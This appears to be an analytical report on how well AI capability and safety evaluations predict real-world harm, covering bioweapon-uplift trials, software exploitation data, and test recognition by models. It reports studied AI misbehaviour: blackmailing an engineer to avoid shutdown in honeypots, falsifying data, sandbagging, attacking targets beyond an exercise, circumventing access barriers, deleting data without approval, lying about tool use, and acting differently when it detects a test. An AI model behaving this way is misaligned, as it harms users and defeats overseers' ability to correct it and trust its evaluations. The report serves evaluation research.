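A high score leads to harm only through a chain of events. The model has the relevant *knowledge*, and someone turns it into *practical skill*. The model gives *uplift to a person with intent*, so that someone who wants to do harm can do more than they could with a search engine. That person makes an *attempt*, and the attempt *succeeds*. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the chain:

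| Evidence | Link it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | Knowledge | Whether a user can ask the right questions and act on the answers |
| Agentic benchmark | The model's own skill at computer work | Physical work |
| Uplift trial on a computer | Volunteers' gains on digital tasks | Physical work, intent |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Volunteers' practical skill with and without a model | Obtaining materials, secrecy, intent |
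| Incident records | Attempts and successes that someone noticed | Which model the attacker used, if any |

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$H = N\,a\,s$$

where $N$ is the number of people who want to carry one out, $a$ is the chance that one of them tries, and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Most tests bear only on $s$, and only on part of it. Suppose that an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of making a sound plan and a 5 per cent chance of carrying out a sound plan, so that $s$ is 1 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) A model that made every plan sound would raise $s$ to 5 per cent. It could do no more than that without also helping with the practical work, however high its score on a test of planning. A model might also raise $a$ by convincing people that an attack is within their reach, which capability tests don't measure.

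The most direct way to validate dangerous-capability tests is to correlate models' scores with the attacks people carried out using them, but this is impossible for biology because deliberate biological attacks are very rare. If no model has contributed to one, every model has the same outcome, zero, and the correlation is undefined. A single attack would hardly help, because the correlation would depend on which model the attacker happened to use.

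Real misuse is also partly hidden. A failed attempt may never come to light, and investigators may not learn whether the attacker consulted a chatbot. Researchers can't fill this gap with experiments, because they can't recruit people who want to spread a disease and see how far they get. They have to test earlier steps instead, using harmless tasks and volunteers who mean no harm.

### Virology questions

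The best-known test of the first link is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own areas. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of the virologists.

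Virologists can know a lot about virology and still score 22 per cent, because each question lists between 4 and 10 statements and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, a score of 22 per cent corresponds to judging 74 per cent of statements correctly, and the model's 43.8 per cent corresponds to 85 per cent. The model still has a clear lead, but it doesn't know twice as much as the experts.

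Scores have continued to rise. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4 per cent on the virology test. In July 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the biosecurity group had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. But reported scores aren't always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions, omitting the 172 that need images. It also reports that Beam, a model from November, scored 61 per cent on a related test about human pathogens, compared with 31 per cent for experts.

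The same report says that the virology test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A low score is more informative than a high one, which only removes one reason for thinking the model safe. A model that scores below experts probably can't replace their advice, unless it underperformed on purpose. METR explains that companies relied on this argument to help rule out risk until models overtook experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

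### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without biological training could use models' knowledge. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

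Novices with AI did much better than novices without it. On the virology test, the two groups scored 27.7 and 5.1 per cent, and experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. On the human pathogen test, the three scores were 41.3, 10.4 and 31.0 per cent, in the same order. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices with AI, at 32.5 per cent against 25.3.

The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, which is a slight exaggeration. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. The odds rose more because they are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the chance of failure fell.

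The study has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned participants only for the coding and agentic tasks. Only ten people took the multiple-choice tests, including the virology test, though each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI. Participants also knew which condition they were in.

A larger limitation is that the study's outcome measure is also a set of benchmarks. A novice can paste a virology question into a chatbot, so a model that does well on a test will almost inevitably help a novice do well on the same test. The study does show how much of the models' knowledge novices used. Novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, which by the uplift formula from the previous section means they got a correct answer from a model and adopted it about 24 per cent of the time. If the models were right on about 44 per cent of questions, novices used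 a little over half of the correct answers available to them. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them.

In one task, where everyone had received the key scientific paper, the novices with AI did no better than those without it (53.4 against 58.2 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit novices usually get from the models comes from help finding the relevant literature, which would matter less to an attacker who already had it.

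### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest test of practical skill is a trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The AI group used models available from June to August 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

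Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The interval around the actual difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial is good evidence against a gain that large, but it can't rule out that AI doubled a small chance of success. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

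The other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI typically multiplied success by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because someone who reaches a late step has usually also passed the earlier ones.

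Participants with AI thought it was less helpful at the end of the trial than they had in the second week, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a cause of the small effect other than *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from a text. Tacit knowledge is a natural explanation, but if it were the only one, better chatbots would make little difference.

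One task began with choosing the right materials from a supplied collection and a suitable method, which required no manual skill. Mistakes in this choice explain many of the failures that had seemed to point to poor laboratory technique. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far, notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and 4 more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41 per cent. The original analysis gives a rate of 21 per cent because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, even though many of them had also asked for wrong ones.

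If the models had guided all 60 people to the right choice and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more skilled at the manual work. Still, the models' wrong advice evidently hindered many people. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written requests, which novices tend to write.

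### Evidence on newer models

No laboratory trial as large as the Active Site trial has tested the models of 2026. METR, which helped run that trial, notes that four leading models came out while it was under way. Four people spent more than a year preparing it. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how informative the faster benchmarks are.

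Most of the newer evidence comes from written work. In a virology trial that *Section 2* summarises from the Mythos Preview card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who used that model still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. That is a considerable improvement, but a plan with four critical errors would presumably fail.

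Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It adds, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Both judgements come from tests of the early links, and no one has checked them against outcomes. In an outside review of the decision, MCNAIR asks for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

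Anthropic doesn't always treat a high score as evidence of higher risk. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with higher risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. The same reasoning applies to much of the evidence on biology.

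Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block risky requests, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. A stranger with bad intentions can therefore get different amounts of help from them, even though their underlying capability is identical. You can't predict much about misuse from a capability score unless you also know who has access and how well the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards of 2025. They may still not have found the safeguards easy to overcome, and developers have since added stronger ones.

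### Do the scores overstate or understate the danger?

One reading of this evidence is that high scores overstate the danger, because practical barriers remain. Models that outscored virologists on a written test in 2025 didn't clearly help novices in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues recount that earlier trials with GPT-4 and other models of that period also found little or no advantage over the internet in planning an attack. The work in the Active Site trial was even easier than a real attacker's would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

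The trials may instead understate the danger. Each trial tests one set of models with people who are still learning to use them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. After a trial ends, models improve, users gain experience, and other companies build tools that make the models easier to use. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of experience is a weak protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and concludes that existing models could guide a motivated user.

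Automation may also take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock supplies, and handle some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show how much such a system would help a novice.

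The Active Site trial tested novices, so it did not measure how much AI helps a trained biologist. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A state programme might gain less in relative terms, since it already has experts, but even a small gain could matter more there.

The first reading fits the evidence better for mid-2025 models and untrained users. The benchmarks and the forecasts both exaggerated what a beginner could do. The trial is a poor guide to late-2026 models, because Rodriguez and colleagues have identified specific errors that limited the effect and that newer models don't make. A repeat would probably find more uplift, but nobody knows how much more.

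Even a large uplift in a trial wouldn't translate directly into a number of attacks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold increase in novices' success would double the total risk if novices accounted for a quarter of it and the rest stayed the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and no data can yet confirm their estimate, but it is one of the few attempts to quantify how uplift in a trial would affect the risk of real harm.

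### Software flaws and attacks

In cybersecurity, the last steps from capability to harm are easier to observe, because attacks on software are common and often leave traces. Test scores have risen here too. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models for cyber work, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outscored Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in its system card. If such scores predicted harm directly, we would expect attackers to be exploiting many more software flaws.

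VulnCheck (2026), a security firm, counted more than 48,000 newly recorded software flaws in 2025. The French outlet Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the flaws recorded in that period. The share was 1.9 per cent a year earlier, and Clubic's November report still put it near 1.4 per cent.

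This is reassuring up to a point, but the share can fall even while attacks increase. Researchers who use AI to find and report flaws increase the number of reported flaws, while criminals who use it to attack increase the number exploited. The share falls if the number reported grows at a faster rate than the number exploited.

If the 495 exploited flaws were 1.4 per cent of the total, there were about 35,000 new flaws in the first half of 2026. If the flaws of 2025 were spread evenly over that year, attackers exploited about 460 of those from its first half, or 1.9 per cent. By this rough estimate, the number of new flaws rose by almost half in a year, while the number exploited rose by less than a tenth. But if the share really was still 1.4 per cent when the total passed 100,000, attackers had by then exploited about 1,400 flaws, and the monthly number exploited must have more than doubled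 after June, even though the share was steady.

Rapid7's data also support the calmer view, at least through the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter the firm counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40. But Rapid7 (2026) had reported in March that exploited flaws of this severity more than doubled in 2025.

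VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have become faster, perhaps with the help of AI, but a surge of new flaws would shorten the median on its own, because more of the flaws available to attack would be recent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025.

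All these counts depend on who is looking for exploited flaws. VulnCheck links much of the rise since 2024 to WordPress plugins, whose flaws several security firms had begun to register on a large scale. Recent figures will also grow as more evidence of past attacks comes in. Each exploited flaw counts once, however many servers attackers used it to break into.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

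On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that month that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

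Five days without a disaster is weak evidence when the median flaw on VulnCheck's list takes 80 days to come under attack, although attackers would probably move faster on a flaw this valuable. The warning also changed the outcome, because some large organisations temporarily limited access to their sites and others presumably hurried to install the fixes. When a warning leads people to take precautions, the test behind it looks less accurate, which is a form of criterion contamination.

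The models in this case helped find serious flaws in widely used software, which supports the narrow claim that skill at finding flaws carries over from tests to real programs. Whether that skill causes harm depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first.

### What would a better check look like?

VulnCheck also tracked 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI tools and found evidence that 14 of them (1.3 per cent) had been exploited, about the same as the overall share. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, sees this as a sign that frontier models currently help defenders more than attackers.

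He may be right, but we can't tell from the 1.3 per cent figure. The list contains flaws whose finders said they had used AI, and criminals don't file such reports. A flaw that a criminal found with AI would appear in the records, if at all, as an ordinary exploited flaw. We would also expect a low figure if the models were very capable and defenders got to use them first. Low real-world harm therefore doesn't prove that a cyber benchmark is an invalid measure of ability.

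Researchers also can't compute a validity coefficient from these counts. A correlation across models would require knowing which model each attacker used. Without that, they can only compare the totals over time with the rising scores, and the two would correlate simply because both rise.

Researchers could learn more by comparing flaws instead of models. They could take several thousand flaws published in the same months, have a model try to exploit each one in a closed test environment, and record which ones attackers later exploited. Attackers exploit hundreds of flaws a year, which would be enough for a reasonably precise estimate. If they mostly chose flaws that the model could exploit, the test would at least help predict which flaws get attacked. But that could happen without any help from AI, since a flaw that is easy for a model to exploit is probably easy for a person too. It would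 be stronger evidence of AI misuse if flaws that only the newest models can exploit were attacked more often once those models, or open-weight models of similar ability, became widely available.

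## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

A model can cause harm even when nobody is misusing it, for example by deleting files it was never asked to delete or reporting a check it never ran. Developers test for this behaviour before release, but the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards.

Work psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what people can do when they try hard and know that someone is watching, from *typical performance*, what they do day to day. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli asked supermarket cashiers to ring up standard trolleys of groceries as fast and as accurately as possible, and compared their speed with their everyday speed on the electronic tills. The correlation was only about 0.15 among new cashiers and 0.35 among experienced ones. A later pooled analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*,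 found a correlation of about 0.42. By Dunlap's rule, this means that the better of two workers in a trial is also better in everyday work 64 per cent of the time.

The tests divide in a similar way. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008), tests of knowledge and skill formed one factor and measures of motivation formed another, and the two correlated at 0.44.

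Capability benchmarks are meant to measure the best a model can do, while reliability and safety in use depend on what it typically does. Test results and behaviour in use differ because testers may not try hard enough to draw out an ability, the model may recognise the test and behave differently, and users have different tools, prompts and requests from those in the test.

### Drawing out what a model can do

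A benchmark score is a lower limit on ability, because a better prompt, more time or better tools might have raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about a quarter lower on office tasks when it ran in an unsuitable harness. Researchers call the failure to draw out an ability *under-elicitation*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed each model transcripts of both and asked it which each one was. Earlier researchers had chosen five wordings of the question that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 wordings for the combination of up to five that worked best for each model, then checked the result on other transcripts.

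The study measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The fixed wordings underestimated some models' scores by up to 0.08. All 12 models in the study scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so an error this large could easily change their order.

Under-elicitation may cause a buyer to overlook a good model. It is more serious in a risk assessment, because users who try harder after release may find abilities that the testers missed. Testers could also miss abilities if a model deliberately underperformed, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests.

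### Can models tell a test from real use?

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In each of the three commercial model families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was the best at it. Their results also depended on which model wrote the conversations they used as examples of real use. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote the conversation accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in the ratings. A tester who takes the real conversations from another company's model can therefore get a misleading result.

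In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations with its behaviour in several sets of tests. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it.

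| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Recognition was nearly perfect partly because the comparison was easy. The real traffic didn't include OpenAI's coding agent, so the judge could recognize a coding test by its subject alone. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. But developers use these tests, so it matters that models can recognize them easily.

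A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified all of the tests for cheating, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 per cent of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models (AUROC above 0.7). This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two, but the classifier may be relying on differences in wording that the models don't use.

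### Does recognising a test change the result?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known case. Its score for misaligned behaviour fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested, as the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts. The share of tests in which it said so rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic and others have since shown that changing the internal activity linked to this recognition changes how safely a model behaves, which is good evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour.

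Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It cites another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. A high rate of test recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a safety score, but it doesn't show how wrong the score is.

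A simple calculation shows how wrong it could be. Suppose that a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate $b$ in the rest, the measured rate is

$$m = (1 - q)\,b$$

so the rate without recognition is $m/(1-q)$. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test by Apollo Research in which the model falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. If that were the full extent of recognition, the rate without it would be about 0.34 per cent, still very low. If Astra silently recognised 99 per cent of the tests, it would be 17 per cent.

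Nobody knows which figure is closer. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. That seems right, though it is a stronger objection to Astra's low absolute rate than to the comparison with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. The comparison would still be unfair if Astra recognises this test more often than Sol does, and Apollo couldn't check that because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

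Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, describes safety scores as optimistic upper bounds when models recognise tests, but work by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the same OpenAI system card, suggests that they aren't always. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised the environment as fake, the test overstates the danger.

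Models also mistake real situations for tests, which makes that reading less reassuring. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them. Such errors matter more when tests are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, and a model flagged every test and 5.4 per cent of real conversations, only about 2 per cent of the flagged conversations would be tests. A model that was careless whenever it suspected a simulation would then be careless in about one in 19 real conversations.

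### Faking on personality tests

Personality tests for job applicants have a similar weakness, because anyone can guess which answer an employer wants to a question about punctuality. Applicants seem to exaggerate. A 2006 pooled analysis by Birkeland and colleagues found that they scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss concluded in 1996 that faking hardly affects how well personality tests predict job performance. When they statistically removed people's tendency to give socially desirable answers, the scores predicted performance about as well as before. Critics reply that the questionnaires used to detect this tendency measure faking poorly. They also argue that faking does the most damage among the highest scorers, from whom employers hire. In a 2003 experiment by Mueller-Hanson and colleagues, personality scores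 predicted performance less well among people who had an incentive to look good, especially among those with high scores.

Even if the more optimistic conclusion is correct for people, it would help little with AI models. If all job applicants exaggerate equally, their ranking stays the same, and an employer can still pick the more conscientious one. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave, which a ranking doesn't show. And if all the models behave perfectly because they recognise the test, the test can't rank them either.

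### Does safety training carry over?

A model can do well on a safety test and badly elsewhere even if it doesn't recognize the test, because its safety training may work only in situations like those it covered.

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why* using *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically. One scenario gives the model information that an engineer is about to shut it down, along with evidence of the engineer's affair, which the model could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22 per cent of runs across three such tests.

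The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant resists the temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypot tests only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent. But training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

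The researchers got better results with training examples that were very different from the test. In these examples a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself has no temptation to resist. This training worked as well on the honeypots as training that resembled the test, with a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the failure rate on the honeypots was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

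Training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical safety training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

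OpenAI also offers some evidence of transfer. It built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. One tests whether the model respects a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. This is better evidence than a gain on a familiar test, although the new tests resemble the old ones in other ways and a model may recognise them as tests.

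Companies obtained all of these results on their own models, and Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older, smaller ones. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some methods carry over, but not that they do so reliably. A safety score deserves more trust when the developer states which tests resemble the training material and reports the others separately.

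### Different instructions after release

The instructions a model is given can matter as much as its training. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces with traps such as ambiguous requests and similar-looking files. It ran each model with and without the policy that users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for approval.

| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
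|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Luna and Sol swap places, although the differences between them are small. The first column shows what the training achieved, and the second shows how the product behaves as sold. Neither estimates how often users will see such outcomes, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke them.

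### Forecasts checked against real traffic

The most direct way to check a safety test is to use it to predict how often a model will misbehave, then count how often the model does so after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Researchers took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in use. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies. Because the prompts came from real users, the simulation was hard to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 per cent of the simulated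 conversations to be tests, and 5.4 per cent of the real ones.

Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
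| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7, about what chance would produce. The sample is small, but it suggests that progress on a set of difficult prompts is a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see less disallowed content.

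Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but this figure is inflated because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. Both methods were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In the preregistered formal comparison, the simulation didn't beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It was more useful where rates changed substantially, coming closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 such categories.

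It also beat the difficult prompts in a second registered comparison (p = 0.047), but this result depends on changes the researchers made after GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation before looking at the outcomes and later corrected errors in the inputs. The forecasts they had filed before the release gave a p-value of 0.13.

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The rates in the regenerated replies still differed from those in use, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of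 about 2.5.

The rates in use weren't stable either. For a typical category, they varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions and changes in what people asked may both have contributed. A forecast that is right in the first month can therefore be wrong by the third, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Another weakness is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. Any subtle deception it misses is left out of both, so the forecast still looks accurate.

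Outsiders can use the method too, though less accurately. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method still correctly predicted the better of two models 64 per cent of the time.

### Agents and rare failures

Simulation is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and other software outside the conversation. An untested model could do damage if it acted on live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' replies. When this second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a judge picked the simulated work as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

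OpenAI used this method to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. That is a drop of 53 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 30 to 69 per cent), so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The drop was 57 per cent after excluding runs in which either model showed such awareness. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out that the models recognised tests without showing it in their reasoning.

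Even a perfect simulation would miss rare failures. If a failure never occurs in $n$ independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. A million conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI still considers traditional tests the better tool for rare but severe failures, although GPT-5.2 recognised them as tests almost every time.

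## How should a score enter a decision to buy, release or restrict a model?

How much a score improves a decision depends on its correlation with the outcome, how many models there are to choose from, how common the outcome is and how serious each kind of mistake is. A rough score can therefore greatly improve one decision even though a much better score would make no difference to another. Personnel psychologists worked out most of the arithmetic for hiring, and it applies to AI models with few changes.

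### When does a correlation improve a choice?

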